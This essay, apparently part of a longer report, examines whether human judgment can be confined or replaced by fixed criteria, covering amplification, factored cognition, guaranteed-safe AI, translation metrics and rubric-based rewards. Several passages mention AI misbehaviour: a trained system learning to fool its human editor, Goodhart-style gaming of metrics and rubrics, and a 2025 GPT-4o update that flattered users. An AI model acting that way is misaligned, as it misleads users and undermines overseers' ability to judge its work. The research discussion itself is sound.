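Two scholars of public policy, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, reject the idea of a special class of wicked problems in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018). They prefer to speak of higher and lower "problematicity", which they describe as a distance, mainly a political one, between the people who are inquiring into a problem. In a later paper, Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, sort problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms:

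| | People agree on norms | People disagree on norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge is certain** | Structured | Moderately structured (ambivalence) |
| **Knowledge is uncertain** | Moderately structured (uncertainty) | Unstructured |

A problem can move between cells in this table as people learn more or alliances shift. Hoppe and Turnbull agree with Simon that structure comes from the work people do on a problem, but they think much of it is negotiation, whereas Simon's architect mostly consults his memory. They also warn that powerful people can make a problem look structured by suppressing other ways of stating it. If nobody objects to a criterion, everyone may accept it, or those who don't may have had no say.

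For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the listed attributes of a wicked problem. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) argues from the disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing that any policy problem can show some wicked tendencies, however much science is available. Both can be true, and together they suggest that it is more useful to ask which of the attributes a given problem has than to sort problems into wicked and not wicked.

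### Where to put a road

Suppose a county wants a new road to take lorries off a town's main street. One route crosses a marsh where rare birds nest. The other avoids the marsh, but the county would have to demolish forty houses.

Simon's account fits most of the work on either route. Engineers recall the steepest gradient a loaded lorry can climb, the tightest bend it can take and the height of the worst recent flood. Late in the process, someone notices that the marsh route would cut the fire station off from half the town. Access for fire engines was an *unstated* criterion. Nobody had listed it, but nobody objects to it either, and a program can check it from then on. A language model trained on thousands of planning documents could help a good deal here, because it has something like the large memory that Simon thought AI lacked and might recall requirements that the engineers forgot.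 The danger is that a program starts optimising before anyone notices that a requirement is missing, as happened with the twelve useless bus routes in Laval.

The choice between the houses and the marsh is different because the criterion is *contested*. The groups involved hold different criteria and have no shared way of choosing among them, which is the situation Rittel and Webber describe. The householders want as few demolitions as possible, and a conservation group wants to lose as few nests as possible. Both tests are exact, and a program could apply either in seconds. A third group says the freight should go by rail, so for them the county has stated the wrong problem.

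A program could score every proposal by each group's test, and it could probably predict how the county council would vote. But more data about the birds would not settle how many houses a nest is worth. If the council sets a weight for each, the program can use those weights to compare a thousand variations on the two routes without consulting anyone again. The weights give the program a criterion because the council has the authority to set them. They don't prove the conservationists wrong, and the next council may set different ones.

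Some parts of the problem may also have no criterion. The planners ask a woman who lives near the second route whether she would accept a noise barrier four metres high, and she says she has no idea. When they show her a drawing, she says it would be like living next to a prison. She may already have had a standard that she couldn't put into words, or she may have formed one when she saw the drawing.

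The planners could try to find out whether residents already had a standard or formed it while judging by showing many of them the same drawings in different orders. If residents end up with the same standard whichever drawing they see first, they probably had it already. If their standards vary with the order, the process supplied part of the standard. Simon mentions a similar effect in architecture, where starting with the façade leads to different kinds of house than starting with the arrangement of the rooms. This is only suggestive, since different houses might satisfy the same requirements. There is much better evidence that people often disagree about criteria than that they often have none.

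If no criterion exists until people judge, a machine could not get one from any questionnaire. It would have to show people drafts and collect their reactions. The order of the drafts would then help determine the standard by which people judged the final design, and training that rewarded approval would favour whichever order made them easiest to please.

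## The view that judgment can be confined to a small human part

People who hold the third view accept that humans should make some decisions, but think that these are few and that machines can do the rest against fixed criteria. They want to organise most useful work the way the county could organise its choice of road, with the council setting the weights and a program comparing the routes. AI safety researchers have proposed several designs for this, which differ in where they place the human decisions.

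### Taking people out of the task

In the first design, which Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to explore, people do most of their judging before the machine starts. They restate a goal as an exact task that doesn't mention human wishes. A solver then works only on that task, and people decide what to do with the answer.

Confining judgment to a small human part works for Go, which a program can learn by playing against itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more useful case. Biologists may want the shapes to design medicines, but the program doesn't need information about that purpose to predict them. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that machines can do some superhuman science without modelling people. He would bet against the same being true of scientific reasoning in general, because he thinks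 a system can learn reasoning from people far more easily than it can discover it on its own.

Garrabrant wants more research on the approach because the resulting system might be easier to oversee, though he doesn't claim it will probably work. If a system's job doesn't require thinking about people, an overseer who catches it doing so knows something is wrong. If the job does require a model of people, the overseer has to tell understanding them from manipulating them, and Garrabrant doubts that anyone will manage this. Shah agrees that oversight is harder in that case but is more hopeful. He also thinks the protection would weaken as systems became much more capable, because a system seeking resources could learn about people quickly.

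The design is weakest where people translate the goal and where they use the answer. Garrabrant suggested turning the construction of a quantum computer into mathematical questions, but said he didn't know how. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that it isn't obvious how someone with a superhuman theorem prover would use it to make the future better. It also points out that a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever designed them, so even an abstract task may carry information about people.

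### Splitting the question

The second design is for goals that nobody can restate exactly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it iterated amplification. It trains a model to answer questions by repeating four steps:

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines their answers.
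2. A second model learns to imitate the person's choice of subquestions and way of combining answers.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without splitting anything.

At first the model's answers are random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns to copy the person's answers, and the person can then answer slightly harder questions with the model's help. This process repeats, and if all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person.

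A person deciding which of two transit designs is better might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model could split "more useful" further, by route and group of riders, so nobody has to judge a whole network at once. But combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these along with everything else. Human judgment is therefore part of every step that combines answers.

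Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. One amounts to asking where a card will be after ten repetitions of the same shuffle. This can be split into asking where the card will be after five repetitions, then where a card in that position will be after five more. A short hand-written program stood in for the person. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program. So a model can learn this way without an outside score, and teaching it to split questions can take far fewer examples than teaching it to answer them. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

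### How much the feedback reveals about people

Shah told Garrabrant that how much a system learns about humans depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. Developers could use amplification to train a physics system on human decisions, and it could still know little about people. A marketing system would have to know about people regardless of who or what scored its work.

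Garrabrant replied that amplification also asks the person to oversee how the system reaches its results. A measurement can confirm a result in physics, but there may be no neutral way to judge lines of reasoning, so the person's feedback would carry a lot of information about people. Shah provisionally accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before they talked. He guessed that feedback on process would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up, and add perhaps 1 percent in a marketing system. Garrabrant agreed that it would add little in marketing but suspected that even a little might bring the system closer to manipulation.

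If they are right, process feedback adds the most human information in the fields where the first design looks most promising. A developer could give feedback on results alone, but both men thought this would defeat much of the purpose of amplification.

Garrabrant also suggested that amplification should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people inside it, because the values ought to come from whoever uses the system. He was less sure about social questions. In the transit example, an alien could work out how long each bus takes, but to say which network was better it would have to weigh a pensioner's longer walk against a lower fare.

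### Judges who see one step

Ought (2020), a research nonprofit, tested a similar idea, called factored cognition, with people in place of models. The idea is that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of the problem.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole argument failed.

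| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges did better than chance, but this is weak evidence for the method. Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row. Three other settings for the last row gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the best setting used something close to the lowest estimate, so one sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. With that setting, the method still rejected more than half of the true claims. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

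Language models can now do some of the splitting. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), people checked 120 factual questions that a model had divided into steps and found 103 of the divisions valid. Answering the parts in isolation can also be useful in itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. In one example, the original question describes two coworkers, a woman and a man, and asks which is the stronger engineer. The instructions for splitting the question say to leave out unnecessary details, so the model that judges the coworkers' work need not be told their sex.

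### When the quality belongs to the whole

The main objection to splitting is that a whole can have a quality none of its parts has. Ought found a paragraph on Ebert's site that described a film's heroine putting up with one indignity after another. No single sentence said much about whether the film was good, but the paragraph as a whole was clearly positive. A judge who saw only one quotation from it would miss this. Ought expects larger arguments to help but did not test any.

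Work can also have faults that don't appear in any single part. An essay on whether a town should keep its swimming pool might have one paragraph on what the pool costs, one on the children who learn to swim there, and six on the roof, all accurate and well written. A judge who sees one paragraph at a time would find nothing to object to, but a reader of the whole essay would see that it is mostly about the roof and never answers the question.

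Someone who favours splitting can add questions about how the parts fit together, such as whether one paragraph contradicts another. Ten paragraphs make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a machine can easily check them all. But someone has to think of the right questions, and a problem that no question covers can be missed, just as it can when a rubric omits an item. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Their trained model can treat a problem as a whole, but it learns from answers produced by splitting. If the person combining those answers misses a quality of the whole, the model has no obvious way to learn it.

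A simpler reply is that a person can read the whole thing at the end. Even if machines made thousands of small checks on the pool essay, an editor would need only five minutes to notice the roof. This reply works well for an essay but less well for a transit plan, whose thousands of pages may be too much for anyone to take in. The human check also stays small only if it comes at the end. If developers used the editor's verdicts to train the system, the editor could have tens of thousands of attempts to read, and the system might learn to fool the editor.

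### Proving that a system meets a specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a third design, in which a system has to come with a proof or some other quantitative guarantee of safety. It has three components:

- The *safety specification* is an exact statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what the system's actions would lead to.
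- The *verifier* checks that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or has at most a stated chance of violating it.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier confirms that the risk is below a set limit. People have to get the specification and the world model right, but they don't have to understand the AI system or its proof. They can rely on a proof checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

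The objection about wholes can be partly answered for this design, because a whole is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe even if they can't define correct object recognition for its cameras.

A proof is only as good as the world model, however. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps should then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

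(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000.

The specification is even harder to write for open-ended work. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a definition might refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. The criterion would then depend on a human verdict again, and the world model would have to predict that verdict.

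They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. This reduces the risk described by Goodhart's law, but it suits safety better than quality. For example, a bus network could meet every safety requirement and still be useless to passengers.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this design. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast, and expanded its work on verification tools. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The goal is for a small human team to steer a much larger fleet of AI agents.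 Ammann treats as an open problem how the people affected should decide which risks and tradeoffs a specification allows.

### What "small" means

The human part of a task can be small in the hours it takes, the number of decisions it involves, or how much the result would change if people decided differently. A part that is small in one of these senses may be large in another.

The toy problem needed 24,000 calls to the splitting program. A person who made each of those decisions in a minute would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Supplying ten million correct answers at the same speed would take about 80 working years. The human part takes far less time by comparison, but it still requires 24,000 decisions, although a single bad split would hardly affect what the imitator learned.

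A limit on acceptable risk may be a single number, but Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such criteria by collective deliberation, which could occupy hundreds of people for months. If thousands of AI agents then build systems to the same specification, the number affects all of those systems.

All three designs aim to save hours, and the first and third also try to keep the decisions few. None of them makes the consequences of those decisions small, and the consequences may grow as machines do more work based on each decision. Where a program is easy to rerun, people can measure the effect of a human decision by replacing it with another reasonable one. Holliday's α takes a few seconds to type, but moving it from 0 to 1 nearly halved the average trip in Laval and more than doubled the total driving time.

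## Whether a computed score can replace a human reader

Researchers in machine translation have been trying to replace human readers with a formula for more than twenty years, because a team may change its translation system every day and human evaluation can take months. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) offered a program as an "understudy" to human judges, for when a team needs evaluations quickly or often. People first write one or more good translations of each test sentence, called references, and the program measures how closely a system's output matches them.

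### How BLEU works

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. With one reference, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each n, the program finds the *clipped precision* p_n, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Clipping means that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs there. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would get full marks for single words against "the cat is on the mat". With clipping it gets 2 out of 7.
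2. The program takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product. If one precision is zero, so is the score.
3. It multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty* BP, because a fragment such as "of the" can have perfect precision. BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

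BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take the drug with food" and a system writes "the patient should take the drug with food". All 8 of its words match, as do 6 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 runs of four. The geometric mean of these proportions is 0.69. The output has 8 words and the reference has 9, so the brevity penalty is e^(−1/8), or 0.88, and the BLEU score is 0.61. That is a high score for advice that could harm someone. In the original BLEU study, a native English speaker's translations of 500 Chinese sentences scored 0.26 against two references. The scrambled output "take the drug with food the patient should" also scores 0.61, because it splits the sentence only where the missing "not" had already prevented a match.

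The accurate paraphrase "do not give this medicine at mealtimes" scores 0 because "not" is the only word it shares with the reference. Adding a second reference with that wording would raise the paraphrase's score, but it would not lower the score of the advice that says the opposite.

ROUGE is a similar family of scores for summaries. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and combines the share of one text that the sequence covers with the share of the other. The reversed advice scores 0.94 and the paraphrase scores 0.13.

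### What human readers made of the scores

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on three commercial translation programs and two human translators. Its scores correlated with the ratings of ten native English speakers at 0.99 and with those of ten Chinese speakers living in the United States at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear correlation. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rests on only five data points and the two humans were far ahead of the programs. The English speakers also rated only readability and fluency, so they would not have marked down a fluent translation for leaving out a "not".

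*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes a larger problem, which appeared in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute. Of seven systems translating Arabic into English, the one that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. In one reference translation, an Iranian politician "would boycott" a conference. The judges' top-ranked system produced "will not attend", which earned no BLEU credit for the matching sense, but the judges gave its sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. BLEU's second-ranked system matched about as many n-grams with a garbled sentence that never mentioned his absence, and the judges gave it 3 and 2.

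BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the judges' scores for meaning when their favourite entry was included, and 87 percent when it was left out. The favourite was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU vastly underestimated the quality of Systran, a system built on hand-written rules. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for comparing similar systems or tracking changes to one system, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

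Word overlap did even worse on conversation, where good replies to the same remark may share no words. If someone suggests seeing a film, "Oh sure!" and "Nah, I hate that stuff" are both reasonable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had 25 volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5, with five replies for each of 20 Twitter contexts and 20 technical support contexts. The best overlap score, a version of BLEU that matches only single words and word pairs, had a rank correlation with the volunteers' ratings of 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on technical support. ROUGE's correlations were 0.12 and 0.05. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the volunteers were judging something consistent that word overlap mostly failed to measure.

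Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers may measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood as a stand-in for the patient's health. Most correlations for whole translation systems reached 0.70, the level he counted as medium, but those for single translations and for programs that generate other kinds of text were poor. Even for whole systems, the correlation varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.90 in yearly evaluations of German-to-English news translation.

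Reiter also noticed that the human ratings were themselves a proxy, since people usually want a translation that someone can use. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

### Good rankings from bad scores

BLEU can rank whole systems well and single outputs badly because many of its errors come from chance differences in wording, which tend to average out over many sentences. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that outputs "East Asian economy" when every reference uses "economy of East Asia". The system loses credit it deserves, but a competing system will lose credit in the same way on another sentence.

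Suppose the error on a single sentence is typically 0.2 in either direction, and errors on different sentences are independent. The typical error in an average over 500 sentences is then 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. If two systems really differ by 0.05, the averages will almost always put them in the right order, though the worse system will often win on a single sentence. (BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, which is not quite the same as averaging, but errors cancel in much the same way.)

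Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If BLEU underrates a rule-based system on most sentences, a longer test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Such errors also distort training, as when a grader scores confident answers above correct ones. And many uses of a translation depend on a single text rather than an average, such as a leaflet read by a patient.

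### Scores that learn from readers

Developers trained later metrics on human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) outlines how one widely used example, COMET-22, works. A language model already trained on text in many languages turns the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that partly represent their meaning, and COMET computes a score from these lists. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings of earlier translations. Most of those ratings came from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions.

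A language-model grader needs no such training. The user gives a general-purpose model the source text and its translation and asks for a rating. But the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers have usually trained it on people's preferences between replies.

BLEU depends on people too, since someone has to write the references, but unlike COMET it doesn't predict what a reader would think. That prediction makes COMET a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and a system optimised for it is rewarded for learning what pleases raters. The expected benefit is that COMET can recognise a good paraphrase, and for several years the results supported this. The report on WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics, cited in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), has "Stop using BLEU" in its title and calls neural metrics "better and more robust".

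### The 2025 comparison

The pattern only partly held in 2025, when Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of automatic scores with human ratings across 16 language pairs. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100, with 33 labelled "flawed" and 66 "good". The table gives averages for the 14 pairs that had reference translations. The first column of figures shows how well the scores agree with the raters about which of two systems is better, allowing for how clear the difference is. The second shows how well they agree about which of two translations of the same passage is better, including ties.

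| Score | Method | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap with a reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | Overlap of short runs of letters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to a reference, without training on ratings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained on human ratings, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
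| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | General language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a set evaluation procedure | 0.846 | 0.549 |

Language models were best at rating whole translation systems, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did worse than BLEU on single passages. BLEU also beat COMET-22, clearly on systems and very slightly on passages. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older methods surprising and do not claim to have explained it. They note that the organisers had chosen difficult texts, with longer passages and more languages than in earlier years. COMET-22 was trained on ratings of older translations, while BLEU used new reference translations of these texts by professional translators. A metric trained on human ratings may need new ratings when the texts change, just as BLEU needs new reference translations.

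Sentinel-cand scores a translation without access to the source or the reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. Lavie and colleagues included it to test whether a score could do well without that information. On single passages, it agreed with the raters slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did. A program can therefore partly match human ratings by scoring how well a passage reads, but it could miss the error in the reversed drug advice, which reads perfectly well.

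Optimisation may explain part of COMET's poor result. Some translation systems produce many candidates and use an automatic metric to pick one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that rankings by automatic metrics may favour such systems. In an analysis of systems that "hill-climb" metrics, Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset of the translation systems. COMET-22's agreement with the raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, which only brought it level with BLEU, whose agreement hardly changed. Goodhart's law would predict this rise if developers had been optimising for COMET or similar metrics.

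Newer language models may do better than these. WMT (2026) plans to include GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash as baselines in this year's task, in which programs find each error in a translation and rate its severity. The conference takes place at the end of October. Human annotators still mark the errors against which the programs are scored.

### How closely a score could agree

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any score can match them. In the dialogue study, pairs of individual volunteers agreed only moderately, even though the two groups' ratings were almost identical. The groups agreed better because individual errors cancel out, which is also why BLEU ranks systems better than it ranks sentences.

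Suppose each reader's rating is a shared verdict plus an independent error, and two readers' ratings correlate at ρ. A program that reproduced the shared verdict exactly would correlate with either reader at

√ρ

If two readers' scores correlate at 0.64, a program that reproduced the average score of a large panel would correlate with each reader at about 0.80. It would agree with each reader better than they agree with each other, even though its scores would contain no information beyond the panel's average. A grader that reaches "human-level agreement" therefore agrees with a reader about as well as a second reader would, which is below the 0.80 that is possible.

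The WMT25 organisers collected a second rating of most translations so that they could score a human rater the same way they score a metric. The second ratings arrived too late for a complete analysis, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall on single passages comes from the automatic scores and how much from disagreement between raters.

The formula also assumes a shared verdict, and Papineni and colleagues' judges may not have had one. The English speakers saw a clear difference between the two human translators, but the Chinese speakers could not reliably tell them apart. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the Chinese speakers paid more attention to meaning and less to style. An average of the two groups' scores would represent neither group, and a grader trained on one group would be a poor substitute for the other.

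### Length, order and a familiar style

Developers now use language-model graders well beyond translation, including to check work against rubrics, compare professional work in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and review research papers. These graders can be biased towards the longer of two answers, the answer in a particular position, or the answer that most resembles their own writing.

Developers can correct for the order of answers without human judgment. They show the grader each pair twice, the second time in reverse, and call it a tie if the preferred answer changes. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. An extra paragraph in an answer about a drug may be padding, or it may contain the warning about food interactions. Developers could deduct points for each word, but they would need people's verdicts on answers of different lengths to know how many points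 to deduct.

Style is even harder to score. Developers can use a second model as a judge, but if the scores change as much as they did for Yin and colleagues, the change doesn't show which judge is closer to what people think. Two models may also give similar scores because they learned the same preferences from similar text.

Lavie and colleagues report that researchers who built deliberately difficult tests found further weaknesses in translation metrics, including susceptibility to fluent but irrelevant text, systematic gender bias, and poor correlation with human ratings in languages with little training data.

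### Doing without human verdicts

Almost all of these scores rely on human references or ratings. One entry in the 2025 comparison, UvA-MT, used neither. Its score was the average probability that a language model assigned to the words of the translation. By a simple count, it picked the system that raters preferred in 47 percent of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The same model was also an entrant in the translation competition, so some of the translations it scored were its own. This is the result of a single entry, so it doesn't show that every such method must fail.

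Another possibility is to translate the output back into the original language and compare the result with the source. That might catch the missing "not", and it needs no references or ratings. But a system that copied the source unchanged would get a perfect score.

A more promising approach is to measure what happens when people use the text. A hospital could give patients translated leaflets and record whether they take the drug with food. The paraphrase would do better than the reversed advice, without anyone rating either. This is close to the evidence Reiter wanted, and it works because the leaflet has a purpose that someone can state. However, the method is slow, and testing leaflets that might be dangerous would be unethical. It would also fail to detect the problem with a leaflet that patients obeyed because it terrified them.

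To show that a computed score can replace human readers, researchers would have to choose a score that uses no human ratings or human answers to the test items, and keep it unchanged while developers build systems to maximise it. Bilingual readers who had not seen the scores would then rate individual translations of new texts, some produced before this optimisation and some after. The score would pass if, on both sets, it agreed with the readers' average rating at least as well as a typical reader agreed with the average of the others. None of the studies above reports a score that has passed such a test.

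A score could also prove better than the human readers. If it flagged a missing "not" that most of the panel had overlooked, they could reread the text and see their mistake, as a radiologist can when rechecking a scan after a biopsy.

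## Whether helpfulness and good explanation can be broken into checkable items

Advice and explanations are meant to serve the person who asked, whereas a translation has to be faithful to a source text. Developers could judge an answer's success by that person's rating, by an expert's rating, or by whether the person can afterwards do something they couldn't do before, but these measures can give very different results.

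### Ratings and results

Students can be poor judges of how much they have learned. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues ran an experiment in introductory physics classes at Harvard (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019). For one topic, half the students heard a polished lecture while the others worked through the same material in small groups. For the next topic, they swapped. Students scored higher on tests after the group work but felt they had learned more from the lectures.

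Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot got more practice problems right than students who practised without AI, but did worse in a later exam without the chatbot. They didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave hints designed with teachers' help largely avoided the harm.

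Users and some expert testers disagreed about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable numbers.

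### What a test of the learner leaves to judgment

We can seemingly compare explanations by testing readers instead of asking for opinions. If students who read one explanation solve more problems than students who read another, nobody has to judge which was clearer.

But someone has to write the test that measures whether an explanation worked. Suppose a student asks for the probability that a six-sided die shows neither an odd number nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2. A student who forgets about multiples of 5 will also get 1/2, because the only one on the die is 5, which is already excluded as odd. On a twelve-sided die, the same mistake gives 1/2 when the right answer is 5/12. Students who learn a shortcut from an explanation could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. The teacher has to decide which test matters, how long to wait before giving it and how much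 an unfamiliar problem should count.

People therefore use judgment to write the criterion rather than to grade each explanation. This still requires much less judgment, since one test can score any number of explanations. Where people agree on what students should be able to do, explanations are hard to check, but checking them does not depend on judgment.

Advice is harder to check. If a woman asks whether to leave her job, nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out, and she may have to judge for herself whether her life got better. Outcomes also arrive too slowly for most training. To compare eight explanations by how well people learn from them, a training method would need eight groups of similar learners for each question, so developers usually score the text itself.

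### How a rubric produces a score

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines them as explicit criteria split into independent units that a grader can verify one at a time. The units usually have weights, and the grader is usually another language model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that allows for undesirable items, which have negative weights. If w is an item's weight and g is 1 when the item holds for the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

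R = (sum of w·g over positive items + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative items) / (sum of all |w|)

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A four-item rubric might grade two answers like this:

| Item | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 10 | Yes | Yes |
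| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 6 | No | Yes |
| Suggests another way to ease the pain | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to skip doses of warfarin | −10 | No | Yes |

The first answer scores (10 + 4 + 10)/30, or 0.80. The second scores (10 + 6 + 4)/30, or 0.67, although following it could give her a stroke. A weighted sum lets points earned on other items make up for a dangerous error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for questions about images by marking some items as essential and giving zero to any answer that fails one of them.

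Neither method helps with a fault that nobody listed. A third answer that met all three positive items and left the warfarin alone would score 1 even if it also recommended turmeric capsules, which may increase bleeding in people who take warfarin.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers in 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the rubric items for each conversation, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. To validate this grader, OpenAI compared its judgments on individual items with those of physicians. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

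That is good evidence that a model can apply an item such as "warns about bleeding". It is much weaker evidence that an answer that meets all the physicians' items is good advice, because a grader could apply every item correctly and still give full marks to the answer with the turmeric.

### Gains from training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics, previously a way to test models, to train them. A language model writes a rubric for each medical or science question, and the trained model's score against that rubric is its reward. This worked better than having a grader give each answer a single overall rating.

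Rubrics can give partial credit, which helps because a model trained with the GRPO method learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured this effect while training a model to reword questions for a search engine. Scores differed within only 6.5 percent of groups with a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44 percent when the reward combined a rubric and a formula for scoring search results. The trained model's search results improved by up to 6 percent on one measure and 6.7 percent on another.

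Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard needed little expert time to build a four-item rubric. Experts graded about 100 reworded questions and explained their grades, and the explanations became the rubric. Before training, the researchers checked the rubric's scores against expert grades they had held back. This check could catch a bad rubric early, but a hundred examples from an untrained model can't include tricks the model learns during training.

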